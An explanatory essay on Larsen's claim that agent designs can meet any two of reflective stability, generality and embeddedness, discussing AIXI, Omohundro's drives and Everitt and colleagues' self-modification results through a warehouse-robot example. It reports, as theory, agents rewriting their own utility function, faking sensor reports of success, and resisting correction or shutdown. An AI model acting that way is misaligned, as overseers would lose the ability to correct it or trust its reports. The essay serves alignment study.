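# Reflective stability, generality and embeddedness: which pairs of these properties an agent design can satisfy

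## The claim and its three properties

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal. Examples include chess programs, animals, and hypothetical machines that could do most human work. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its goal even if it could rewrite its own program. It is general if it can pursue goals well across many kinds of environment, including ones its designer did not foresee. It is embedded if it is a physical part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of parts that the world can change.

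Anyone who wants a highly capable machine to stay safe has reason to care about all three properties. A machine without generality cannot do much, and one without reflective stability may drop the goal its designer gave it. Embeddedness is unavoidable, since any machine someone builds will be part of the world. Larsen wrote in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on the forum LessWrong, that he could satisfy any two of the three properties but did not yet know, even in theory, how to make an agent with all three.

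He gave one design for each pair. For stability with generality, he proposed an agent that simulates the entire future of the world for each action it could take, scores those futures with a utility function (a rule that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes) and takes the action with the highest expected score. For generality with embeddedness, he proposed local search, which makes small changes to a design and keeps those that score better. Given enough computing power, such a search could produce intelligent agents, as evolution did. His example for stability with embeddedness was "a sponge or a current day ML [machine learning] system".

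Larsen opened the page on 8 November 2022, so the comment dates from then or later, and "current day" refers to the machine-learning systems of late 2022 at the earliest. Those systems have changed a good deal since, so the half of the example that relies on them, rather than on sponges, needs checking again with each generation.

The comment is a few lines long and appears under a longer note by Larsen about what trained systems come to value. Neither defines the three properties. "General" in particular could mean several things, and how hard the properties are to combine depends on which is meant.

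### A warehouse robot

The definitions are easier to test on a simple imaginary robot that works in a warehouse. Its goal is to sort boxes onto the right shelves. At each moment its sensors deliver a 20-bit reading, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible readings. It then takes one of four actions: drive forward, turn, grip or release. The program that picks the action is in a steel cabinet against the warehouse wall.

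The robot can open that cabinet and rewrite the program using only its four existing actions. It drives up to the cabinet, grips the door, pulls it open, and rearranges the memory cards inside with the same gripper it uses to move the boxes.

The warehouse has far more states than the million readings the robot can receive. Fifty boxes that can each sit in any of a hundred places already allow 10^100 arrangements, so a vast number of situations produce the same reading, and the robot cannot tell them apart from a single reading.

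### Reflective stability

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard definition in *Reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. A successor is any agent that the first one builds or becomes by changing itself.

The words "in some regard" matter because an agent can be reflectively stable in one regard and not in another. The robot might keep its goal of sorting boxes through every rewrite, yet replace its method for estimating a box's weight as soon as it found a better one. Its goal would then be stable and its method unstable, which would not be a problem. Calling an agent "reflectively stable" is therefore incomplete without specifying the regard. Larsen leaves it out, but his longer note makes it fairly clear that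 his claim is about whether an agent's values survive. He worries there that much of what made a system look well behaved in training would not pass to its successors.

Yudkowsky separates stability from a weaker condition, reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve a successor that is like itself in that respect, even if it might also approve successors that are not. His example is the expected utility satisficer, an agent that settles for any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold and does nothing if no plan reaches it. A maximizer, by contrast, accepts only the plan with the highest expected utility.

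Suppose the warehouse robot is a satisficer with a threshold of 900 correctly sorted boxes a day, and it is considering two programs to replace its own. One is another satisficer with the same threshold, from which the robot expects 920 boxes a day. The other is a maximizer, from which it expects 990. The robot would approve either program, because both figures exceed 900. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent, because the robot can accept a successor that satisfices, but it is not reflectively stable, because the robot's rule gives it no reason to reject the maximizer.

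The gap between the two conditions grows with each rewrite. If the robot picked at random between those two kinds of program each time, and a maximizer once installed stayed a maximizer, the chance that the robot was still a satisficer after ten rewrites would be 1 in 1,024. A designer might have chosen a satisficer because a machine that stops at "enough" seems less dangerous, but consistency would give that designer very little protection.

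An agent can also fail the weaker condition. An agent that follows causal decision theory rates each action only by what the action causes. Suppose such an agent expects someone to inspect its program, predict its behaviour and reward it according to the prediction. After the inspection, nothing the agent does can cause a better prediction, so it will ignore the prediction when it acts. Before the inspection, though, changing its program would cause a better prediction, so the agent has a reason, by its own standard, to replace itself with something that does not follow causal decision theory.

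Yudkowsky's example of a property that does pass the stronger test is a utility function that counts only paperclips. An agent that maximizes paperclips expects fewer of them from a successor that wants something else, so it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. This holds under ordinary circumstances, but there are exceptions. If a stranger credibly promised the agent a billion paperclips if it deleted its interest in paperclips, accepting might better serve its present goal.

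The paperclip case also shows that calling an agent "stable" doesn't mean it is good, which Yudkowsky flags as a likely source of confusion. Stability preserves whatever is there, including mistakes, and a paperclip maximizer that stays one is bad for anyone who wants the metal for something else. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) treats it as an open question whether an AI system's alignment, meaning the fit between its goals and those of the people it works for, must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to it.

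The definition concerns what an agent would do if it had a choice of successors, and this condition raises a problem that affects Larsen's third design. It is easy to imagine the warehouse robot having such a choice, but hard to say what having one would mean for a sponge. A sponge can be called stable because it never swaps its way of living for another, but it never has the opportunity to do so, and its stability therefore doesn't show how it would choose.

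### Generality

A formal version of generality exists, though Larsen does not cite one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Most described an individual who deals with an outside environment, has a goal there, and copes with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. From this, Legg and Hutter drew an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

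Their definition names no particular faculty, such as memory or abstract reasoning. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so they can compare a dog with a prediction algorithm. An agent that tries a vast number of solutions may eventually find a good one without being intelligent, so their definition also emphasizes learning as quickly as the problem allows. This matters for Larsen's second design, where the search itself may be slow and blind. The general agent in that design is what the search finds.

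To make the definition mathematical, Legg and Hutter model the agent and its environment as two systems that take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a perception that includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. They use rewards because an agent with one built-in goal could be tested only on that goal, and because some kinds of agents cannot be given a task in words. Experimenters cannot explain tasks to animals in words either, so they use food as a reward.

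The measure itself is a weighted sum over environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives an action for each history of signals, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment μ from that set. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

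An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 30 bits has a weight about a million times smaller. An agent that does perfectly in the 30-bit environment and earns nothing elsewhere therefore scores far less than an agent that collects one per cent of the reward in the 10-bit environment. The formula gives higher scores to agents that do tolerably well in many simple worlds than to specialists, as a measure of generality should.

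Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Υ also depends on the programming language used to define K. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to change which of two agents scores higher. A real warehouse, with its forklifts and damaged labels, would take a very long program to simulate, so success there adds almost nothing to Υ. A buyer of warehouse robots would want a different weighting, perhaps one that covers other warehouses, odd-shaped boxes, and a broken conveyor belt.

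The reward signal causes a subtler mismatch, because Υ scores an agent on a different goal in each environment, while the warehouse robot has the same goal everywhere. For such an agent, generality has to mean success at one goal across many environments. This sense fits best with goal stability, since an agent that takes on whatever goal the latest environment rewards has no lasting goal to preserve.

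The most serious limit of Legg and Hutter's formula is that it treats the agent and environment as separate systems that interact only through signals. No environment in the sum can change the agent's policy directly, as someone could by opening a cabinet and altering the warehouse robot's program. The formula therefore cannot score the actual robot. At best it scores an idealized copy whose program nothing can alter.

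### Embeddedness

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what goes wrong when theorists drop that separation, explains the difference through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing, and he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

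Emmy is part of the real world she acts in. She cannot hold an accurate model of that whole world, because she is smaller than it. Her decision is also part of the world, and since only one action ever happens, it is unclear what it means for her to pick a "better" action than the rest. She can improve herself, but she can also do it badly and end up with goals she did not want.

*Embedded Agency* calls agents like Alexei "dualistic". Its formal example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and chooses actions that lead to high expected reward on that basis. No computer could run AIXI itself. It is computationally more powerful than anything in the environments it considers, so it could not exist inside one of them.

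The survey lists four features of an embedded agent, and the warehouse robot has all of them. First, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. The warehouse usually affects the robot's program through its sensor, but a box that falls on the cabinet and jolts a memory card loose also affects the program, without appearing in any sensor reading. Second, an embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so the cabinet cannot hold a complete description of a warehouse that includes the cabinet. Third, it can reason about and improve itself, which for the robot means opening the door. Fourth, it is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, in this case steel and silicon that a forklift can damage.

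These features are connected. Because the robot is made of parts, it can change itself, and things can reach it by unplanned routes.

Suppose instead that the program runs on a computer in another city, which sends commands by radio, and that nothing in the warehouse can affect that computer except through the 20-bit readings. The robot's body has not changed, but the agent is now very nearly Alexei. This supposition is never quite true of a real computer, because the warehouse's owner pays the electricity bill and can stop paying it if the boxes pile up. Strictly, then, every real machine is embedded, whatever its designer's theory assumes. A design "lacks" embeddedness when it is mathematics that no object inside the world could carry out, or when its good behaviour depends on a separation between agent and world that a real machine would not have.

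Embeddedness also makes the question of stability more pressing, because Emmy can rewrite herself and Alexei cannot. A dualistic agent can still face a version of the question. If Alexei's game let him build a character that kept playing after he put down the controller, he would have to decide what that character should want. When Larsen calls a planner outside the world reflectively stable, the term has to refer to which successors the planner would choose to build in that world.

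### The logical form of the claim

Larsen claims that a design exists for each pair of properties: stable and general, general and embedded, and stable and embedded. He also reports that he does not know of a design with all three. He does not prove that such a design is impossible, or claim to have a proof. Arrow's theorem in voting theory looks similar because it lists conditions on a voting rule that seem reasonable but cannot all hold together, but Arrow proved that impossibility.

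| Pair of properties | Larsen's example | Property it lacks | Status of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and general | A planner that rolls out entire futures of the world | Embeddedness | A mathematical description |
| General and embedded | Local search with enough computing power to repeat evolution | Reflective stability | A recipe, with natural evolution as precedent |
| Stable and embedded | A sponge, or a machine-learning system of the comment's date | Generality | Real things |

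The last column shows that the three designs satisfy their pairs in different senses. Sponges exist. The search design has a precedent, because evolution has produced general agents, including humans, although nobody knows how much computing power a repeat would take. The planner exists only on paper. If a paper design is enough to establish a pair, then a paper design that combined all three properties would solve Larsen's problem, provided that it described an agent small enough to fit inside its world.

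An example that has two of the properties also leaves open whether another design with the same two could have the third. Sponges are stable and embedded but not general, but other stable and embedded designs might be. Turning the open problem into an impossibility result would require a proof that *no* stable and embedded design can be general, and the examples do not provide one.

Each property comes in degrees, which is why Legg and Hutter's measure of generality is a number. Stability can cover more or fewer of an agent's features, and it can hold for one rewrite or for a thousand. Embeddedness depends on how many routes lead from the world into the agent's program, and the radio-controlled robot has far fewer of them than the robot with the cabinet. Whether one agent can have all three properties is therefore an easy question if any degree of each will do. People are embedded, quite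 general, and stable in at least some of their values. The hard question is whether an agent can be about as general as a person or more so, live inside its world, and approve only successors with its own goals, through as many rewrites as it chooses to make.

Proving or disproving the claim would require definitions under which one agent could have all three properties at once, and the definitions above are not yet compatible. Yudkowsky's definition of stability assumes that the agent can change its own code, while Legg and Hutter's definition of generality assumes that nothing in the environment can change the agent's policy.

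## Planning over whole trajectories gives stability and generality

A planner works out where its options would lead before it acts. Larsen's stable and general design predicts whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of world states over time, and compares them all. It is general because the same procedure works in any world it can predict. It keeps its goal because it judges a change of goal like any other action, by the trajectory that would follow.

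### The procedure

The planner begins by listing every course of action open to it. For each one it predicts the trajectory that would follow or, where chance plays a part, every trajectory that might follow and the probability of each. Its utility function gives each trajectory a number. The planner multiplies each number by the trajectory's probability, adds up the products for each course of action, and takes the course with the highest total:

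$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid a)\, U(\tau)$$

Here a is a course of action, τ (tau) is a trajectory, P(τ | a) is the probability of that trajectory if the agent takes that course, and U(τ) is the trajectory's utility. The sum is the expected utility of a, and "arg max" gives the course that maximizes it.

Suppose the warehouse robot scores a trajectory by the number of boxes on the correct shelves at noon. It can take a short aisle or a long one. The short aisle is clear with probability 0.8, in which case the robot sorts 10 boxes. If it is blocked, the robot gets stuck and sorts none. The long aisle is always clear but leaves time for only 9 boxes. The short aisle yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 boxes on average, so the robot takes the long one.

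Larsen allows his planner to have a preference ordering over trajectories instead of a utility function. An ordering would be enough if every course of action had a certain outcome, but outcomes in the warehouse are uncertain. The ordering ranks 10 boxes above 9 and 9 above none, but it doesn't determine how large a risk of ending up with none is worth taking to get the tenth box.

A good planner can also gather information before choosing a route. Suppose the robot can see from a corner whether the short aisle is clear, and that turning back from the corner to the long aisle leaves time for 8 boxes. If it goes to the corner and then chooses, it sorts 10 boxes with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, for an average of 9.6, which is better than either fixed route. To find such plans, the planner has to average over the readings it might get and, for each reading, maximize over the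 actions it could take next.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard writes this alternation as two equations. With a constant discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, the equations of Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, become:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

The history h lists every action and observation so far, and u(h) is the utility the agent assigns to having reached it. In the upper equation, the value of a history is its own utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The lower equation gives the value of an action by averaging over the observations o that might follow it, weighted by ρ (rho), the agent's beliefs about what it will see. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through every possible future.

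### AIXI

Only ρ changes in this procedure from one world to another. A designer who knew the warehouse perfectly could write the correct ρ into the program. If the designer knows only that some computer program could simulate the environment, the planner becomes AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assembles AIXI from older parts. Decision theory already solves the planning problem for an agent that knows the true probabilities. For an agent that doesn't, Bayesian statistics replaces the true probabilities with a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Hutter includes every hypothesis that a computer can simulate, following the philosopher Epicurus's advice to discard no explanation that fits the evidence. He gives simpler hypotheses more weight, following Ockham's razor. The resulting agent chooses its action at step k by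 this rule:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that simulates an environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is now a universal computer that runs it. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that would output exactly the perceptions e₁ to eₘ in response to the agent's actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Every perception e includes a reward r, and the bracket is the total reward from the present step to the final step m. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over perceptions and maximizing over actions, as the robot did at the corner.

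AIXI needs no separate mechanism for learning. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits simulates a warehouse where the robot's gripper always works, and one of 1,003 bits simulates a warehouse where it fails on every third attempt. At the start, the always-works program has eight times the weight of the other. When the third grip fails, the always-works program drops out of the sum because it would have produced a different perception, and the robot plans from then on with the programs that fit what happened. Environments that involve chance need no special treatment either, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains.

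The planner, AIXI, counts as general because it assumes only that its environment comes from a computable probability distribution, according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one of the papers that set out the theory. AIXI also has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because the measure weights environments in essentially the way AIXI does, and AIXI maximizes expected reward under those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence in this sense.

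A top score on a weighted average doesn't guarantee success in any particular world. AIXI explores only when its current beliefs make exploring look worthwhile, and agents of this kind may explore too little and keep a wrong model of their surroundings. An AIXI robot that started out sure enough that a safe aisle was dangerous might never enter it and never discover its mistake.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) attributes to AIXI's measure of complexity and its sum over all possible computing machines. A program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but its output doesn't show when it has settled. Researchers have built cruder approximations that do run, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This supports the idea that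 one procedure can cope with several unfamiliar worlds, though these worlds were tiny compared with a warehouse.

AIXI pursues reward, while the warehouse robot is supposed to pursue sorted boxes. Hibbard's equations allow any utility function u with any beliefs ρ, so they cover both. A designer could keep AIXI's beliefs and make u the number of sorted boxes. The resulting planner would have one fixed goal and could learn any computable warehouse, which is the combination Larsen needs.

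### Why the planner keeps its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the classic argument that such an agent would protect its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he extends the case of the paperclip maximizer to other goals. A system that came to pursue something else would usually achieve less of its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that a sufficiently advanced system will have it unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He claims this for almost all systems, with exceptions for some that would want to modify their utility functions.

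Part of Omohundro's argument concerns systems that don't start with a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk on the same paper, describes a chess machine that also has to play draughts. Before each action, the machine has to decide how much a good result in one game is worth in the other. He expects self-improving systems to settle such conflicts by writing their preferences down as a single utility function. Larsen's planner starts with a utility function, so Omohundro's argument applies to it without this step.

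The argument assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of changing its goal and judges them by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when either condition fails. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other picks the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately gave it far more freedom than a real machine would have, because an agent that declines unlimited opportunities to change itself will also decline a few.

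They then compared three ways for an agent to calculate the value of an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over what the agent might perceive next, h is the history including that perception, and V is the value of everything after it, calculated in the same way. The agent's present utility function and policy are uₜ and π, and the ones the action would install are uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also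 judges by its present utility function, but it expects the newly installed policy to choose its actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot can keep its goal of sorting boxes or rewrite its program so that it values staples. If it keeps its goal, it will sort 10 boxes and make no staples. If it switches, it will make 100 staples and sort no boxes.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
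|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 (boxes, judged by the box goal) | 100 (staples, judged by the staple goal) | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10 (boxes) | 10 (boxes, because it expects to go on sorting) | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 (boxes) | 0 (boxes, because it expects to make staples) | Refuses |

The hedonistic robot compares a number of boxes with a number of staples as if both were in the same unit. It also has no reason to settle for a utility function that counts staples, because Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by installing one that gives every situation the top score of 1. If γ is 0.95, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and working on the original task cannot earn more. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function by sending a command. It sends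 the command and then cares only that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about its own survival, and people could find it hard to stop.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever modification it chooses. The ignorant robot therefore has no reason to choose or avoid the staple program. If it picks that program by a coin toss, it will expect to deliver 10 boxes but deliver none. It might just as easily damage its own circuits.

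The theorem for realistic agents supports Larsen's example. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent is acting optimally now and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some particular perception. Because the agent's beliefs give every possible perception at least a small probability, that bad choice lowers the new policy's expected value below the value of keeping the old one. An optimal agent therefore rejects the new policy. Any policy it adopts must act optimally at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

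Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this is close to a tautology, since the realistic calculation is by definition the expected utility that the designer cares about. Their proof goes further by showing that the result holds for every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, and for every later version of the agent. The result covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that the agent will never reach.

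The theorem also permits harmless changes. A realistic robot may install a faster program that makes the same decisions, or even a staple-lover's program if that program would somehow sort boxes just as well. The theorem therefore guarantees that the robot's behaviour will keep serving the original goal, but not that its successor will share that goal, as Yudkowsky's reflective stability requires. This slightly weaker guarantee is just as good for a designer who cares about boxes.

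Larsen's planner is realistic if it does what he describes. It predicts the whole trajectory that follows from an action, including what its altered self would do, and scores that trajectory with its current utility function. Plain AIXI is different. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect them are typically ignorant. That ignorance does no harm while the assumption holds. An ignorant robot even reasons correctly about a second robot it might build, because it treats the second robot as part of the environment. It makes mistakes only about changes to its own program.

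An agent that keeps its utility function may still feed it false inputs. A realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but if that function depends on what the chessboard program reports, the agent may alter the program to report wins. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world, so that an agent that blinds its own sensors becomes worse at its task. In one of his examples, an agent earns utility by predicting a variable that it can observe directly, which holds its value for four steps at a time. The agent averages 0.875 per step if it keeps watching the variable and 0.5 if it feeds itself fake observations, so it keeps watching. Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this only in simple examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

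Goal-keeping is also a problem for the designer. If the original utility function contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses staples.

### What the proofs assume

Hibbard proved a similar result before Everitt and colleagues did. In his version too, the agent chooses an action and its next policy together, picking the pair with the highest value. He proved that an optimal agent of this kind always picks its current policy as its next one.

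He argues by contradiction. Suppose that at some point the agent would switch because another policy was worth strictly more. Then there must be at least one observation after which the other policy is worth more than the original. Both policies have the same utility up to that point, so the other policy's extra value must come from the next action and policy it selects. But the original policy, by definition, selects the best pair available, so the other policy cannot be worth more.

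The proof needs a rule for ties. Hibbard has the agent change only for a strict improvement, since a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule the result also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant robot would keep its box goal because staples look no better to it, even though it doesn't know they would be worse. Everitt and colleagues' theorem for realistic agents doesn't use the rule, so its guarantee is stronger.

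Two further assumptions matter more for Larsen's claim. Hibbard (2015) states both explicitly in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*: the environment can access the agent only through observations and actions, and the agent has enough resources to calculate its own equations. His heading for the result is "Cartesian Dualist Agents with Unlimited Resources", where "Cartesian Dualist" refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

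Together these assumptions remove embeddedness. The rule about access excludes cases where a falling box jolts a memory card loose in the robot's cabinet, or a technician opens the cabinet and changes the program. The rule about resources provides a computer large enough to evaluate every future of the warehouse, but an embedded robot's computer would have to be inside that warehouse. Everitt and colleagues' model comes slightly closer to embeddedness, because the agent's actions can rewrite its program. But they consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, and they assume that it knows what each change would do and that its perceptions don't depend on how it has modified itself.

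Assuming unlimited resources also leaves out one of the main reasons a real machine would have to change itself. Hibbard notes that a planner with limited resources can only approximate its equations, and that more computing power would improve the approximation. But the planner can't use its present computer to work out in time what it would decide with a better one. The equations are written as if the agent had already finished the calculation, so they give it no way to value a faster processor.

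The proofs therefore show that a planner outside its world has good reason to keep its goal, but they don't address whether one that is part of its world could satisfy their assumptions.

### The cost of looking ahead

The resource assumption is demanding even without chance. Suppose the warehouse is deterministic and the robot knows exactly how it works, so each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory. With four actions available at every step, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten steps and 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, sequences of twenty.

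A computer that could simulate and score a million trajectories a second would finish the ten-step plan in about a second. The twenty-step plan would take nearly 13 days, and a thirty-step plan about 36,500 years. If each action takes a second, thirty steps may not be enough to fetch one box. A four-hour morning has 14,400 steps, and the number of possible action sequences has 8,670 digits.

The number of possible histories grows much faster under uncertainty. If the robot can't predict its 20-bit sensor reading, each step multiplies that number by about 4.2 million (four actions times 1,048,576 readings). Two steps produce about 1.8 × 10^13 histories, which is more than there were after twenty steps in the deterministic warehouse.

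Real planning programs avoid most of this work. Many sequences of actions end in the same arrangement of boxes, so a program can evaluate that arrangement once and reuse the result. It can also drop unpromising sequences early, or look only a few steps ahead and estimate the rest. These shortcuts make planning practical, but the proofs about goal-keeping apply to an agent that evaluates its options correctly. A robot that looks ten steps ahead may see that the staple program drives more efficiently and miss the staples that begin at step eleven, so it could install the program without contradicting Hibbard's proof.

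## Why a trajectory planner does not fit inside its own world

A faster computer would let the warehouse robot plan further ahead, but some obstacles would remain on any computer because the planner is part of the world it predicts. Other obstacles come from limited computing resources or from one particular design, and an engineer could hope to get around them.

### Size

Suppose a complete description of the warehouse takes N bits, and the robot's memory accounts for k of them. The warehouse has 2^N possible states, but the memory has only 2^k. If N is 1,000 and k is 100, each memory state has to represent 2^900 warehouse states on average. A bigger memory doesn't solve the problem, because each bit it adds to k also increases N by one. Larsen's planner faces an even larger problem because it needs a utility for each trajectory, and ten steps of this warehouse allow 2^10,000 trajectories.

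This limit holds in principle, but it concerns the number of states the world *might* be in. A small memory could still hold an exact description of the world's actual state, if that state is regular enough. For example, "every shelf holds forty identical boxes" is a short description for a warehouse of any size. A program can even contain a description of itself, using a trick called quining. *Embedded Agency* accepts that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions. One reader of *Embedded World-Models*, the forum version of the survey's chapter on this subject, likewise doubted that exact models are always impossible for embedded agents.

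An agent with such a description would still have to work out what follows from it, and could do so only approximately. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty logical uncertainty, and ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't account for it. To test a hypothesis against an observation, the agent must know how probable the hypothesis makes that observation. If the robot knows the laws of its warehouse but can't calculate whether they make a shelf likely to collapse, it can't tell whether a collapse is evidence for or against those laws.

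### Whether a coarse model is enough

The robot may not need to track every atom. It could model only boxes, shelves and aisles, much as people do. In general, a coarse model loses nothing if it separates the situations that call for different actions. For example, a robot whose only job is to press a switch when a lamp lights needs one bit of information about the lamp. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* is therefore making too strong a claim in arguing that anything short of an exact model leads to worse actions. The commenter cites the Conant–Ashby theorem, a result about control systems which holds that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

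The robot can't be sure in advance which situations those are. Suppose its gripper slips on half of all attempts, but its model allows for only two kinds of gripper, a good one that slips a quarter of the time and a bad one that slips three quarters of the time. Each slip triples the odds that the gripper is bad, and each firm grip triples the odds that it is good. If the robot starts with even odds, it will put the odds of a bad gripper at 243 to 1 when slips are five ahead, and the odds of a good one at 243 to 1 when firm grips are five ahead. Because neither hypothesis is true and slips and firm grips are equally likely, the robot will keep switching between the two convictions, however much evidence it gets.

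The robot's beliefs lack a grain of truth, meaning that the true world is not among the hypotheses it considers. *Embedded Agency* lists other problems that can result: an agent's probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee even when all its hypotheses are wrong. If it starts by giving a hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024, its total predictive score will never fall more than 10 bits behind that of an agent that trusted the hypothesis from the beginning. The robot will therefore predict slips about as well as the better of its two wrong models. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the known proofs that AIXI, the ideal learner, also chooses good actions assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

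Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* also disagree about what a cut-down planner inherits from the ideal one. One argues that it inherits very little. A strong chess player makes nearly the same moves as someone who consults every chess player and weights their advice by past results, but the strong player consults nobody, so that rule doesn't explain the player's success. Another replies that perfect chess would require searching every line of play to the end, which no computer can do, yet programs that search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest play decently.

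The first commenter answers that approximations of the same ideal can differ greatly in quality. For example, ten terms of one well-known series for π give 3.04, while ten terms of another give 3.1418, even though both series converge on π.

Chess supports the second commenter on ability, since a cut-down planner can be very capable. But Larsen's problem also requires stability, where the point about π matters more. Two coarse planners might both approach the ideal as their computers grew, yet one might still be short-sighted enough to install the staple program today. A coarse model can make a planner small enough for its world, but the designer then needs a new proof that this particular approximation is stable.

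### Predicting one's own actions

The trajectory of a world includes everything the robot will do in it, so an embedded planner also has to predict itself. Suppose the cabinet displays a forecast of the robot's next action on a screen, and the robot reads it before acting. If the robot is programmed to release when the forecast is "grip" and to grip otherwise, any forecast the cabinet displays will be wrong, and more computing power wouldn't help.

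Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives similar limits for physical devices that observe, predict or remember, and these limits hold whatever the laws of physics are. The paper argues against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intellect that knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

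*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a very short proof. In effect, the device must say whether its answer to this question will be "no", and either "yes" or "no" would be wrong. The result holds even in a universe with a finite number of states, and even for a device more powerful than any ordinary computer. A second device built to answer the question that the first gets wrong will also have a question that it must get wrong.

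The argument rules out a predictor that is part of the world and always right about everything in it, however the world uses its predictions. It leaves many useful predictions possible:

- Someone in the next room could forecast the contrary robot perfectly, provided the robot never saw the forecast.
- The robot could forecast events that its forecasts don't affect, such as a conveyor belt stopping.
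- If the robot did whatever the screen told it to, any forecast of its action would come true.
- A forecast can also be a probability. If the robot grips with probability 1 − p after reading that it will grip with probability p, a forecast of one half is correct.

The same problem arises in ordinary competition, even if no one builds a contrary robot. When two people play rock-paper-scissors and each can foresee the other's move, any definite pair of moves gives at least one of them a reason to switch.

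Self-knowledge also interferes with choosing. The planner's formula uses P(τ | a), the probability of a trajectory τ given an action a. In an embedded agent's model, the action is an event with its own probability, so P(τ | a) is the probability of τ and a together, divided by the probability of a. Suppose the robot can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and has already worked out that it will take the ten. The probability of taking the five is then zero, so the probability of any trajectory given that action is 0/0, which is undefined.

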